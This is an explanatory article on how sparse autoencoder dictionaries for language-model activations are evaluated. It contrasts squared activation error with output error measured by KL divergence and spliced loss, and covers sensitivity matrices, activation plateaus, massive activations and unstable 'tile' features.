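# Activation Error and Output Error in Sparse Dictionaries

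## What are the two errors, and how is each measured?

A sparse dictionary is a large set of learned directions used to approximate a neural network's internal activations. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, write each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from the set. In practice the sum never matches the activation exactly, and researchers can measure the mismatch in two ways. The activation error is the squared distance between the activation vector and its approximation. The output error is how much the network's prediction changes when the approximation replaces the vector. The same dictionary can be nearly perfect by one measure and mediocre by the other.

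A language model turns each token, a word or fragment of a word, into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The list has 768 entries in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model still often used in this research. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. The running sum at each token position is called the residual stream. Part of each layer, called attention, also uses the vectors at earlier positions. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one score for each token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

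Individual entries of these vectors are hard to interpret because one neuron may respond to several unrelated contexts. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis. As *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes it, a network represents far more features than it has neurons by storing them in overlapping directions. If this is right, it makes sense to look for directions instead of entries, allow many more directions than the vector has dimensions, and require that only a few be active on any one token. But this remains a hypothesis. Training will produce a dictionary from any set of activations, so a direction it finds need not be a variable the model uses.

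### The sparse autoencoder

The standard way to learn a dictionary is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network in two halves. Take an activation x with n entries and a dictionary of m directions. The encoder computes m strengths, f, and the decoder adds up the directions in those proportions to give the reconstruction x̂:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is one direction of the dictionary, and the matching entry of f is its strength on this token. A direction and its strengths together make a feature (many papers say "latent"). The dictionary usually has many more directions than the activation has entries. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) used a dictionary of 32,768 directions for Qwen3-1.7B, whose residual stream has 2,048 entries, and let 128 directions be active per token.

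Training adjusts the weights and biases to make a loss small. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark suite for SAEs, give the standard form:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the squared error, the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries of the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of all the feature strengths times a coefficient λ that the researcher chooses. Without this penalty, an SAE with more directions than dimensions could copy the activation using hundreds of features at once, which would be uninformative.

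Researchers measure sparsity by L0, the average number of active features per token. The three common designs keep it low in different ways:

- ReLU with an L1 penalty, the version above, pushes every strength towards zero, and the features that get there are off.
- TopK keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero, so no penalty is needed and the loss is the squared error alone.
- JumpReLU gives each feature its own threshold, zeroes whatever falls below it, leaves the rest unchanged, and penalises the number of active features directly.

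The L1 penalty depends on the size of the strengths as well as their number, so the features that stay on come out too weak and the reconstruction gets worse. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) gave this defect as a reason for JumpReLU. Training can also lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, for example by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction. Trainers usually prevent this by fixing the directions at unit length.

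Error generally falls as more features are active, so an error score is hard to use without its L0. Even a low error at a low L0 doesn't guarantee that the dictionary reveals any structure. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) describes the limiting case of an infinitely wide dictionary with one active feature per token. Such a dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly by storing a separate direction for each, but it would reveal no structure.

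### Measuring the activation error

The plainest score is the mean squared error (MSE), the squared distance averaged over tokens:

MSE = mean of ‖x − x̂‖²

Some papers also divide by the number of entries. Either way, the MSE depends on the scale of the activations. Multiplying every activation by ten raises the MSE a hundredfold, even though the dictionary is no worse. This matters in practice because the typical length of an activation vector differed by three orders of magnitude across the four models Ognev and colleagues studied.

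So most papers normalise. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), in the form used by Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, divides the squared error by the activations' total variance around their mean x̄:

FVU = mean of ‖x − x̂‖² / mean of ‖x − x̄‖²

Explained variance = 1 − FVU

A perfect reconstruction has an explained variance of 1. Using the mean activation as the reconstruction for every token scores 0, and anything less accurate scores below 0. Ognev and colleagues measured −1.139 when they reconstructed Qwen3's activations from a leftover subset of the features.

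Similar formulas can give different scores. Ognev and colleagues use two in the same paper. In training, they divide each token's squared error by that token's squared length, then average the ratios. In evaluation, they divide the total squared error over all tokens by the total squared distance from the mean. The training formula gives the dictionary credit for reconstructing the mean activation, and it weights short and long vectors equally. Scores also depend on which tokens are included. Rajamanoharan and colleagues leave out special tokens, such as the one that marks the start of a sequence.

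### Splicing, and measuring the output error

None of these scores involves running the rest of the model. He and colleagues say as much of explained variance: it does not account for what a reconstruction error does downstream. To find that out, researchers splice the reconstruction into the model:

1. Run the model on some text as normal and record its next-token distribution P at every position.
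2. Run it again on the same text up to the chosen layer, and pass the activation x at each position through the SAE to get x̂.
3. Put x̂ where x was and let the remaining layers run on it, with the model's own weights frozen.
4. Record the new next-token distribution Q and compare it with P.

The replacement normally happens at every position at once, so an error at one token can affect the prediction several tokens later through attention.

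There are two standard ways to compare P with Q. The first is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, also use as a training target:

D(P‖Q) = sum over tokens i of P(i) × ln( P(i) / Q(i) )

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Its unit is the nat with the natural logarithm and the bit with a base-2 logarithm (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Papers report the average over positions.

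The second is the increase in cross-entropy loss. A language model's loss at a position is −ln of the probability it gave to the token t that actually came next in the text, so splicing changes the loss by

ln P(t) − ln Q(t)

averaged, again, over positions. The same quantity goes by "delta LM loss" in Rajamanoharan and colleagues and "splice cost" in Delisle and Tan.

The KL divergence at a position equals the expected loss increase if the next token were drawn from the original model's own distribution P. Real text does not follow P exactly, so the measured loss increase can differ from the KL. An early blog post, *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, explains that KL measures deviation from the original distribution, while the loss difference measures how much worse the model has become at predicting the true next token. A spliced model can deviate substantially without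 getting worse. It can even get better, so the loss increase can be negative, while KL cannot.

*ScopeSAE* (2026), for example, reports that with 64 active features its dictionary had a KL divergence of 495, on that paper's scale, against 109 for an ordinary TopK dictionary, yet splicing it in lowered the loss. The paper's explanation is that the reconstruction discards parts of the activation that do not bear on the prediction and shifts probability towards the correct token, so the high KL divergence reflects sharper prediction rather than damage. That may be right, but for someone who wants to describe the original model, including its mistakes, the shift is still an error, and KL divergence includes it.

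The order of the arguments also matters, because D(P‖Q) and D(Q‖P) are different numbers. The first becomes very large when splicing takes nearly all the probability away from a token that was likely. The second becomes very large when splicing makes a token likely that was almost impossible. From here on, P is the original model's distribution and comes first, as Ognev and colleagues write it. Braun and colleagues put the spliced model first, as does Karvonen (2025) in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, but both use a comma instead of the double bar, so the notation alone doesn't show which divergence their code computes. Papers also use different orders for the same kind of score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the KL divergence after splicing to the KL divergence after setting the activation to zero. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) defines it with the original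 model first, and *C²R* (2026) with the original model last. The two orders give nearly the same result for small errors, but for large ones the order is worth checking before comparing numbers across papers.

### Both errors on a toy case

Suppose a model's activations have three entries and its vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and C. On some token the activation and its reconstruction are

x = (4, 2, −1) and x̂ = (3.8, 2.1, −0.8)

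The differences are 0.2, −0.1 and −0.2, so the squared error is 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.09. Let the mean activation be (2, 0, 0). The squared distance of x from it is 4 + 4 + 1 = 9. If this token is typical of the data, the FVU is 0.09 / 9 = 0.01, and the dictionary explains 99 percent of the variance. (Divide by the squared length of x, which is 21, without subtracting the mean, and the same reconstruction scores 99.6 percent.)

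Now splice. Say the rest of the model turns x into the distribution P below and x̂ into Q:

| Next token | P (original) | Q (spliced) | ln(P/Q) | P × ln(P/Q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3365 | 0.2355 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.4055 | −0.0811 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.6931 | −0.0693 |

The last column adds up to D(P‖Q) = 0.085 nats, or 0.123 bits. The reverse divergence, D(Q‖P), is 0.092 nats. The fourth column shows the loss increase for each possible next token. The loss rises by 0.34 nats if the next token is A and falls if it is B or C, because the spliced model gives B and C more probability than the original model does. If B and C appear in a text more often than the original model predicts, the average loss increase could be zero or negative, even though the KL divergence is still 0.085 nats.

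### What "99 percent" means

The normalised KL score just described is one way to express 0.085 nats as a percentage. If setting the activation to zero left the toy model with equal probabilities for all three tokens, the KL divergence from P would be 0.297 nats, and the spliced model would score 1 − 0.085 / 0.297, or about 71 percent. So this dictionary explains 99 percent in activation space and 71 percent in output space, and both figures are correct. The first means that one hundredth of the squared distance is left over, with every direction counting equally. The second measures how much of the model's prediction survives, relative to setting the activation to zero.

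Published claims often report only the activation error. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained an SAE on the activations of an image model, measured an explained variance of 0.9978, and took this to show that the features preserve most of the information in the activations. That is fair as a statement about variance, but it does not establish that the image model would behave the same if the reconstructions replaced the activations. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) includes "completeness" among its criteria for a good SAE, but reports only MSE for it in the main paper and mentions the output scores as complementary.

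The difference between the two percentages can also go in the other direction, so neither can be inferred from the other. For the SAE that Ognev and colleagues trained on Qwen3-1.7B alone, explained variance was only 0.838, while loss recovered (the share of the loss increase from destroying the activation that the reconstruction avoids) was 0.974.

The two errors also don't always rank dictionaries the same way. Ognev and colleagues compared several methods that learn one dictionary for several models at once, including USAE and a crosscoder. On Qwen3-1.7B, USAE explained more of the variance (0.760 against 0.679), but the crosscoder had the lower KL divergence (0.477 against 0.503). The same reversal appeared on Llama-3.2-1B, with a wider gap in KL divergence (0.570 for the crosscoder and 0.712 for USAE). On the other two models, USAE did better on both measures. When He and colleagues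 varied sparsity on Qwen3-1.7B, they found a milder disagreement between the measures. Going from 80 to 160 active features hardly changed explained variance, but it generally brought the spliced model's loss closer to the original's.

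## Why can a small activation error change the output more than a large one?

The squared error depends only on the length of the activation error, not its direction. But the layers after the splice amplify changes in some directions and nearly cancel changes in others, so a short error in an amplified direction can change the output more than a long one in another direction. For small errors, a single formula covers both cases and shows how much the two measures can differ.

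### From the error to the KL divergence

Write e = x̂ − x for the error vector. Splicing changes the score that the model gives each token i by some amount δ(i). Putting the changed scores through the softmax and into the definition of the KL divergence gives

D(P‖Q) = ln( Σ P(i) exp δ(i) ) − Σ P(i) δ(i)

This is exact. When the changes are small, the right-hand side is close to half the variance of δ, with each token weighted by its original probability:

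D(P‖Q) ≈ ½ [ Σ P(i) δ(i)² − ( Σ P(i) δ(i) )² ]

Raising every score by the same amount therefore leaves the output distribution unchanged, and a small change to the score of a token that the model had practically ruled out has almost no effect. In the toy case above, the scores of A, B and C changed by −0.34, 0.41 and 0.69. Half the variance of these changes is 0.076 nats, compared with an exact KL divergence of 0.085.

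It remains to trace δ back to e. The scores are a matrix W, with one row per token in the vocabulary, times the model's final vector y. For a small error, y changes by about J e, where J is the Jacobian of the remaining layers: a table of how fast each entry of y changes with each entry of x. So δ ≈ W J e, and substituting this into the variance gives

D(P‖Q) ≈ ½ eᵀ F e, with F = Jᵀ Wᵀ ( diag(P) − P Pᵀ ) W J

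Here F is the sensitivity matrix, and diag(P) is the matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The part between Jᵀ and J is the Fisher information of the softmax, a standard statistical measure of how quickly a distribution changes with its parameters. Multiplying by the Jacobian J and its transpose expresses this measure in terms of the activations at the dictionary's layer. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proved the formula for a different purpose, steering a model by adding vectors to its activations with as few side effects as possible.

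The formula has no term proportional to e because the KL divergence is zero when e is zero and can't be negative, so its slope there must be zero. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Jacobian Scopes* that, as a result, the second-order term doesn't depend on the network's second derivatives, and first derivatives are enough to compute it exactly. Doubling a small error quadruples the KL divergence. The reverse divergence, D(Q‖P), has the same leading term, so the order of the arguments hardly matters for small errors.

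The squared error is eᵀe, the same expression with the identity matrix in place of ½F. For small errors, the two measures would always rank dictionaries the same way if F were the same multiple of the identity at every token. Any disagreement between them comes from F weighting directions unequally or differing across tokens. F differs across tokens because P and J do. Where the model is almost certain of the next token, the variance of δ is usually close to zero, and the same squared error changes the output much less than it would at an uncertain token.

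### How far apart can the two errors be?

F is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, so it supplies a set of perpendicular directions, each with an eigenvalue λ that gives the model's sensitivity along it. If e has components e₁, e₂ and so on along these directions, then

squared error = Σ eₖ²

KL ≈ ½ Σ λₖ eₖ²

The KL divergence is half a weighted sum of the same squares, so the smallest and largest weights set its range:

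½ λ_min × squared error ≤ KL ≤ ½ λ_max × squared error

The KL divergence is at its lower limit when the error lies entirely along the least sensitive direction, and at its upper limit when the error lies entirely along the most sensitive one. Rotating the error from one direction to the other, without changing its length, produces every value in between. The squared error alone therefore determines only a range for the KL divergence. The ratio of the upper limit to the lower is λ_max/λ_min, called the condition number.

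Take a case with two directions. Let the total variance be 100 and the eigenvalues of F be 0.005 and 0.8.

| Error | Components | Squared error | Explained variance | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 4 | 96% | 0.01 |
| B | (0, 0.5) | 0.25 | 99.75% | 0.1 |
| C | (0.5, 0) | 0.25 | 99.75% | 0.0006 |

B has a sixteenth of A's squared error but ten times its KL divergence. B and C have the same squared error, but B's KL divergence is larger by a factor of 160, the condition number. More generally, a smaller error can change the output more than a larger one whenever the condition number exceeds the ratio of the larger squared error to the smaller.

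Now suppose a dictionary leaves both errors, A and B, and has room for one more direction. Removing A lowers the squared error by 4 and removing B lowers it by 0.25, so training on squared error would remove A first, even though removing B would improve the output more. Braun and colleagues criticize ordinary training on these grounds. They argue that a feature's effect on the MSE may be a poor guide to its importance for the model's performance, and that a dictionary of limited size may use its capacity on the wrong features.

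### How uneven is the sensitivity in real models?

F is far more uneven in GPT-2 small than in the example. Wang and colleagues computed it exactly in 100 contexts at each of four layers. At every layer, even the closest multiple of the identity typically differed from F by more than 97 percent of F's size. The median condition number was between 5 × 10⁷ and 10⁸, but this figure deserves little weight because it depends on the smallest eigenvalue, which is hard to compute and should be exactly zero in GPT-2 because of layer normalisation, as explained below.

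The effective rank is a steadier measure. It is roughly the number of directions that share F's total sensitivity, so it would be 768 if every direction in GPT-2 small were equally sensitive and 1 if only one mattered. The median was 18 at layer 3, 29 at layer 6, 117 at layer 9 and 131 at layer 11. The same measurements imply that an error in the most sensitive direction typically causes more than 20 times the KL divergence of an average random error of the same length, and more than 100 times at layer 3. Squared error should be an especially poor guide to output error for dictionaries in early layers.

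For two larger models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, the median effective ranks were between 3 and 6, out of 4,096 dimensions. Wang and colleagues could not compute the full matrix at that size, so they estimated it from about 50 leading directions, which caps the effective rank at about 50. Their contexts also came from an experiment on verb forms (run, runs, running), so the numbers may be different on general text. But these caveats are small compared with the gap between 6 and 4,096.

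In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) added random vectors of various lengths to GPT-2's activations and compared each vector's length with the resulting change in cross-entropy loss. The correlation was weak. Short vectors often caused large changes, long ones sometimes did almost nothing, and the effect varied by up to three orders of magnitude depending on the vector's direction. Some of this variation comes from using loss as the measure. The change in loss can be positive or negative, so it will be near zero for some directions even where the KL divergence isn't small.

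Multiplying the gradient of the loss by the added vector gives a first-order estimate of the change in loss. This estimate tracked the actual change more closely than the vector's length did, especially for small vectors and in later layers. For any one error e, the estimate is positive for some possible next tokens and negative for others. Its average over the model's own distribution P is zero, but its average square is eᵀFe. Since the KL divergence is about ½eᵀFe, an error that typically changes the loss by 0.1 nats, up or down depending on the token, has a KL divergence of about ½ × 0.01 = 0.005 nats.

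### Layer normalisation

F already accounts for layer normalisation, because the Jacobian runs through it. Layer normalisation is still worth discussing separately because, in almost any transformer, it keeps one kind of error from changing the output much, even when the error is far too large for the quadratic formula to be accurate.

Before each attention block and each MLP (the part of a layer that works on one position at a time), GPT-2 subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned rescaling. Halving the activation therefore leaves the next block's input unchanged. But the reconstruction x̂ = x/2 has a squared error equal to a quarter of the activation's squared length, which is large for an activation error.

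A change in scale still has some effect, because the block takes in the normalised copy but adds its output to the unnormalised residual stream. If x is halved, whatever the later layers add is twice as large relative to it, so the direction of the sum changes. Wang and colleagues use the Jacobian to make the same point, that normalisation cancels a change in scale inside each block but the residual path carries it forward unchanged. Errors of scale therefore have a small effect on the output, and training a dictionary only on the output does little to correct the length of its reconstructions.

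Adding the same number to every entry of an activation has no effect on GPT-2's output, because every block subtracts the mean from its input, and so does the final normalisation before the output. The eigenvalue for this direction should therefore be exactly zero. Qwen's models use a variant of the normalisation that skips the subtraction, so the same shift can change their output.

Because of normalisation, the effect of an error also depends on the activation's length. An error of length 5 at right angles to the activation turns an activation of length 50 by about 6 degrees, but one of length 500 by only about 0.6 degrees. The next block receives mostly this change in direction, so the difference in length alone can make equal squared errors on two tokens change its input by quite different amounts.

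### Errors at earlier tokens

So far the derivation has followed an error at one position, but a spliced model has errors at every position, and attention carries each one to later predictions. Liu and colleagues study these influences with the Jacobian from an earlier token to a later prediction. When LLaMA-3.2 translated a line of Dante's *Inferno*, for example, the prediction of "world" depended mainly on the Italian word "mondo" earlier in the text. An error on "mondo" could spoil the prediction of "world" while leaving the prediction immediately after "mondo" intact.

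The score changes from all these errors add up before they enter the KL divergence, so they can reinforce or cancel each other. Suppose ten earlier tokens each have an error that alone would produce a KL divergence of 0.001 nats at some later position. If the ten score changes are unrelated, together they produce about 0.01 nats. If they are identical, the total score change is ten times as large as each one, and the KL divergence is a hundred times as large, or 0.1 nats. A dictionary that misses the same direction on every token could produce the second result, and the average squared error would be the same in both cases.

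### Large errors and activation plateaus

The quadratic formula holds only near e = 0, and dictionary errors are not tiny. The average squared distance between two randomly drawn activations is twice the total variance. A dictionary that explains 90 percent of the variance therefore leaves an error about 22 percent as long as the typical distance between two such activations.

Wang and colleagues derive a radius within which the formula's value is reliable, and it shrinks in proportion to the smallest eigenvalue involved. With spectra this uneven, the radius is very small, but it is a worst-case guarantee. In their tests on synthetic softmax models, typical steps exceeded the radius by factors of 82 to 1,183, yet the direction that changes the output least according to F still agreed almost perfectly with the true one. F may thus rank directions correctly at distances where it no longer predicts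 the KL divergence. Whether this holds for real transformers is less clear, because their response to large changes has an unusual shape.

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) described that shape in GPT-2 small in an interim report, *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*. They ran the model on ten-token pieces of web text and changed the residual stream before the second of its twelve layers, at the last position only. In one version, they added a growing multiple of a random direction to the activation. In the other, they rotated the activation from 0 to 180 degrees towards a random one and kept its length fixed, which removed any effect of scale. At each step, they measured the KL divergence from the original prediction.

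When Heimersheim and Mendel started from a real activation and rotated it, the KL divergence hardly moved until about 40 degrees, and then it climbed. They call the flat stretch an activation plateau. A flat start alone would not contradict the quadratic formula, because a parabola is also flat at the bottom. But when they started from a random vector with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the KL divergence rose at once, which is evidence that the plateau is more than the flat bottom of a parabola.

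Heimersheim and Mendel propose that error correction causes the plateau. Under superposition, each active feature adds a little noise to the others, and the network needs some way to suppress it. They acknowledge that the result may show only that GPT-2 behaves strangely on unfamiliar inputs. A plateau could also arise without superposition, in any network that predicts well on text where small differences in the input rarely change the right answer. The plateau's cause matters less for comparing error measures than its shape, because an error inside the plateau barely changes the output, while a slightly longer one in the same direction may change it a lot.

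Dictionary errors show a similar pattern. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) moved layer 6 activations by increasing lengths in the direction of their reconstructions, at all positions and over about two million tokens. The average KL divergence stayed nearly flat at first and then rose roughly in a straight line, instead of curving upwards as the quadratic formula predicts. For dictionaries trained on the output, the curve stayed low for longer and then rose sharply from a length of about 50. For comparison, the average distance between two real activations was 82. A direction that has little effect on the output at the length of the dictionary's actual error can therefore change it greatly at longer lengths.

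Plateaus also appear in models other than GPT-2. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) moved in a straight line between the activations of two different prompts, in OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They measured the distance the final residual stream moved, rather than a KL divergence. Between unrelated prompts, the output typically stayed nearly constant, changed abruptly, and then stayed nearly constant again. The change was sharper in larger models and became sharper during training, while in models with random weights the output changed almost linearly. They saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Gemma, and they don't explain why Gemma differs.

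A later post on GPT-2 Large, *Activation plateaus* (2025), investigated the source of the plateaus. They sharpened layer by layer, so a change made early in the network produced flatter plateaus and steeper edges than one made late. Holding the attention outputs constant during the interpolation made little difference, but holding the MLP outputs constant removed the plateaus completely. The plateaus also remained in a version of the model that other researchers had fine-tuned to work without layer normalisation. The Jacobians of the MLPs spiked at the edge of a plateau. Since F contains these Jacobians, it must change along the interpolation, and a matrix computed at the original activation can badly underestimate how much an error that crosses the edge changes the output.

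A reconstruction also may not sit on a plateau. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found plateaus around real activations but not around artificial ones assembled from SAE features. A reconstruction is also a sum of SAE features, but its features come from encoding a real activation, so it may still have a plateau. If it doesn't, the spliced model would be less tolerant of further error than the original model.

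## What does a high explained-variance score hide?

Explained variance adds up squared errors, so the longest activations count most. In many language models a few tokens have activations more than ten times as long as the rest, and nearly all of that length lies along one direction. A dictionary that reconstructs this direction well scores close to 100 percent even if it reconstructs everything else poorly.

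### Massive activations and attention sinks

Massive activations are very large values in a few entries of the residual stream at a few token positions, usually including the first. Braun and colleagues found first-position activations with a length of about 3,000 in the middle of GPT-2 small.

These values help attention work. An attention head mixes in information from earlier positions with weights that add up to one, so it has to put the weight somewhere even when no earlier token is relevant. Trained models tend to put it on the first token or another token with little content, such as a delimiter. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. According to earlier work summarised by Delisle and Tan, early-layer MLPs write massive activations onto these tokens. The values hardly depend on the text, and they attract attention to those tokens.

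The first principal component (PC1) of a set of vectors is the direction along which they vary most. Even if only a small share of tokens have massive activations, those tokens can determine PC1. If a share p of the tokens lies at a distance D from the others along some direction, the variance along that direction is about p(1 − p)D². In Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 data, 1.4 percent of tokens had massive activations. With D at about 3,000, the variance is 0.014 × 0.986 × 3,000² ≈ 124,000. Their error figures imply a variance of about 4,100 for all the other directions together, so PC1 should account for about 97 percent of the total, close to the 96.9 percent they measured.

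PC1 dominates because of training. In Pythia-160M, PC1 explains 5 percent of the variance at the embedding, 59 percent after layer 2 and 93 percent after layer 3. Its share stays near 90 percent through the middle layers and falls to 6 percent after the final normalisation. In copies of the model with random weights, its share stays between about 4 and 5 percent throughout.

### Splitting the score along PC1

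The squared error is the sum of a part along PC1 and a part at right angles to it, and the variance of the activations splits in the same way. If w₁ is PC1's share of the variance, dividing the total squared error by the total variance gives

FVU_total = w₁ × FVU_PC1 + (1 − w₁) × FVU_content

Here FVU_PC1 is the unexplained fraction of the variance along PC1, and FVU_content is the unexplained fraction of the variance in all other directions, which Delisle and Tan call content variance. If the dictionary reconstructs PC1 almost exactly, the first term is negligible and

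FVU_content ≈ FVU_total / (1 − w₁)

So the reported FVU understates the content error by a factor of about 1/(1 − w₁).

Delisle and Tan tested this on TopK dictionaries with 64 active features per token and four times as many features as the activation has dimensions. They used ten models, from Pythia-70M to Llama-3.1-70B. They trained each dictionary on the residual stream after the middle layer, using five million tokens of Wikipedia text. The error along PC1 made up less than 0.3 percent of the total error, and the approximation was accurate to within 0.2 percent in the nine models where they checked it.

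Qwen-2.5-7B is the extreme case. The dictionary's total FVU is 0.00037, so it explains 99.96 percent of the variance. But PC1 alone has 99.888 percent of the variance, which leaves a fraction of only 0.00112 outside it. Dividing 0.00037 by 0.00112 gives a content FVU of 0.33, meaning the dictionary leaves a third of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. Keeping PC1 exactly and replacing everything else with its mean would already explain 99.89 percent, so what the dictionary reconstructs in the other 3,583 dimensions adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to its score.

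| Model | PC1's share of variance | Explained variance | Explained variance outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 67.0% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.56% | 85.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.17% | 74.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 99.14% | 77.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 95.33% | 79.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 93.33% | 78.3% |

Qwen's dictionary has the best score in the third column and the worst in the fourth. The two Gemma dictionaries have the lowest explained variance in the table, but they do better outside PC1 than the Llama, Pythia and Qwen dictionaries. Differences in explained variance across these models mostly reflect how large their massive activations are.

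The dictionaries did learn structure outside PC1. Delisle and Tan compared them with a baseline that keeps, for each token, the 64 principal components other than PC1 with the largest values. On the same Qwen data, the baseline left 47 percent of the content variance unexplained and the dictionary left 32 percent.

For a single model and a fixed set of tokens, the factor 1/(1 − w₁) is constant, so total and content FVU rank dictionaries in the same order as long as all of them reconstruct PC1 almost exactly. When one doesn't, the order can reverse. Whitening rescales the activations before training so that high-variance directions count for less. On Qwen, the whitened dictionary had a lower explained variance than the standard one because its total error was 2.4 times as high, but its content error was 39 percent lower and it reduced the spliced model's loss from 2.505 to 2.465 nats. Content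 FVU isn't a safe substitute for splicing, because on GPT-2 whitening lowered the content error slightly but raised the spliced loss from 4.114 to 4.136 nats.

### When does the outlier direction matter?

One defense of the ordinary score is that a direction with so much variance is probably important to the model, and PC1 is important. When Delisle and Tan replaced every token's PC1 component with the overall average, the loss rose from 2.58 to 8.44 nats on Qwen-2.5-7B, from 2.60 to 4.61 on Llama-3.1-8B and from 3.93 to 4.73 on GPT-2. Doing the same to a random direction changed the loss by at most 0.01 nats in these models.

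But GPT-2 and Llama don't depend on most of the detail in that component. When Delisle and Tan used the average for the same token position instead of the overall average, the loss on GPT-2 rose by only 0.004 nats, and on Llama it did not change to three decimal places. Both models depend on a large value at the first position, but it can be the same in every text. On Qwen the loss still rose to 4.44 nats, probably because Qwen also has massive activations at later positions, which differ from text to text, and averaging by position removes them.

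In 2024, Braun and colleagues found that the top principal component of GPT-2 small's activations before layer 10 was almost exactly the direction of the first position's outliers. At every position except the first, they replaced the component along this direction with its value at a randomly chosen later position in another text. The KL divergence from the original output was only 0.01, less than for any other principal component in the top 30, even though this direction had the most variance.

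Their local dictionary nevertheless reconstructed this component faithfully at all positions, and had a cluster of 593 features pointing partly away from the outlier direction. A dictionary trained on the model's output and later activations had only 2 such features. This second dictionary reproduced the component almost perfectly at the first position (a correlation of 0.996 with the original) but poorly elsewhere (0.262). The local dictionary used several hundred features on variation that GPT-2 mostly ignores.

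Attention sinks explain how the same direction can matter so much at one position and so little at others. At the first position, the massive component makes up nearly the whole vector, so after normalisation the attention heads receive almost the same input from that token in every text and can use it as a sink. If the component disappears, the heads at later positions have to move their weight to other tokens, which adds information they would have ignored to the residual stream. One change at the first position can therefore affect every later prediction. At an ordinary position, the component is too small to make the token a sink, and replacing it with another small value doesn't change that.

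The exact size of the massive component hardly matters either, because it mostly sets the vector's length, which normalisation removes. Braun and colleagues' measurements support this. Their layer 6 dictionary trained only on the output shrank first-position activations to about 11 percent of their original length, but splicing it in raised the loss no more than splicing in a local dictionary that got the length right. The squared error, however, is very sensitive to the component's size. A 10 percent error on a component of 3,000 adds 90,000 to the squared error, about 22 times the content variance of an average GPT-2 token.

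Gao and colleagues found a different problem at the first position. They scaled every activation to unit length before computing the error, so that long activations at the first position could not dominate the average. In GPT-2, the normalised MSE was lower at the first position than at other positions. Yet in the layers where first-position activations are very long, replacing activations with their reconstructions increased loss and KL divergence significantly more at the first position than elsewhere.

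Gao and colleagues hypothesize that the massive component helps with predictions at later tokens and has little to do with the prediction at the first token. The model may subtract the component near the output, where the first position's activations return to a more normal length. If so, the first token's prediction depends on the small remainder. A remainder of length 64 in a vector of length 3,000 would account for less than 0.05 percent of the squared length, so a dictionary could miss all of it and still have a relative error near zero at that position. They did not test the hypothesis directly, but it is consistent with both the low activation error and the large output error.

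### Features that rebuild PC1

A high score can also hide how arbitrary a dictionary's most important features are. Delisle and Tan trained several dictionaries on each model from different random starting points. They ranked each dictionary's features by how much the spliced model's loss rose when they set the feature to zero. They counted a feature as recurring if another run contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it.

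On GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features drawn at random. In the five worst-affected models, the average ranged from 43.5 to 48. The Gemma models showed the opposite pattern, with 87 and 92 percent of the top 50 features recurring.

This happens because a dictionary can build a single direction out of others in many ways. Suppose it has to reproduce a PC1 component of 3,000, and it has two features at 60 degrees to PC1, one on either side. If it uses both with a strength of 3,000, each contributes 1,500 along PC1, and their sideways parts, each about 2,600 long, point in opposite directions and cancel. The reconstruction is exact. Setting one feature to zero leaves the other's sideways part uncancelled, which adds an error of length 2,600 in a direction that may have nothing to do with PC1, so the feature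 that was removed looks extremely important. Another run could produce features with a different sideways direction and exactly the same squared error.

Delisle and Tan call these partly aligned features tiles. Each dictionary had 38 to 106 of them, about 1 percent of its active features. To test whether the broken cancellation caused the damage, they removed only the sideways part of each top-50 feature and kept its contribution to PC1. This reproduced 88 to 100 percent of the rise in loss in GPT-2, Qwen and two of the Pythia models. The share was lower in Llama-3.1-8B (71 percent) and Pythia-6.9B (78 percent), so in those models removing the contribution to PC1 probably caused part of the damage.

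Tiling also depends on the training loss. TopK training does not penalize the features' strengths, and tiles need larger strengths than a single feature aligned with PC1. Adding such a penalty to the GPT-2 dictionaries raised the recurring share of the top 50 features from 6.4 to 94.9 percent, while FVU only went from 0.00484 to 0.00483 and L0 from 64.0 to 63.5. Two dictionaries can thus have nearly the same explained variance and sparsity but differ greatly in how many of their top features recur.

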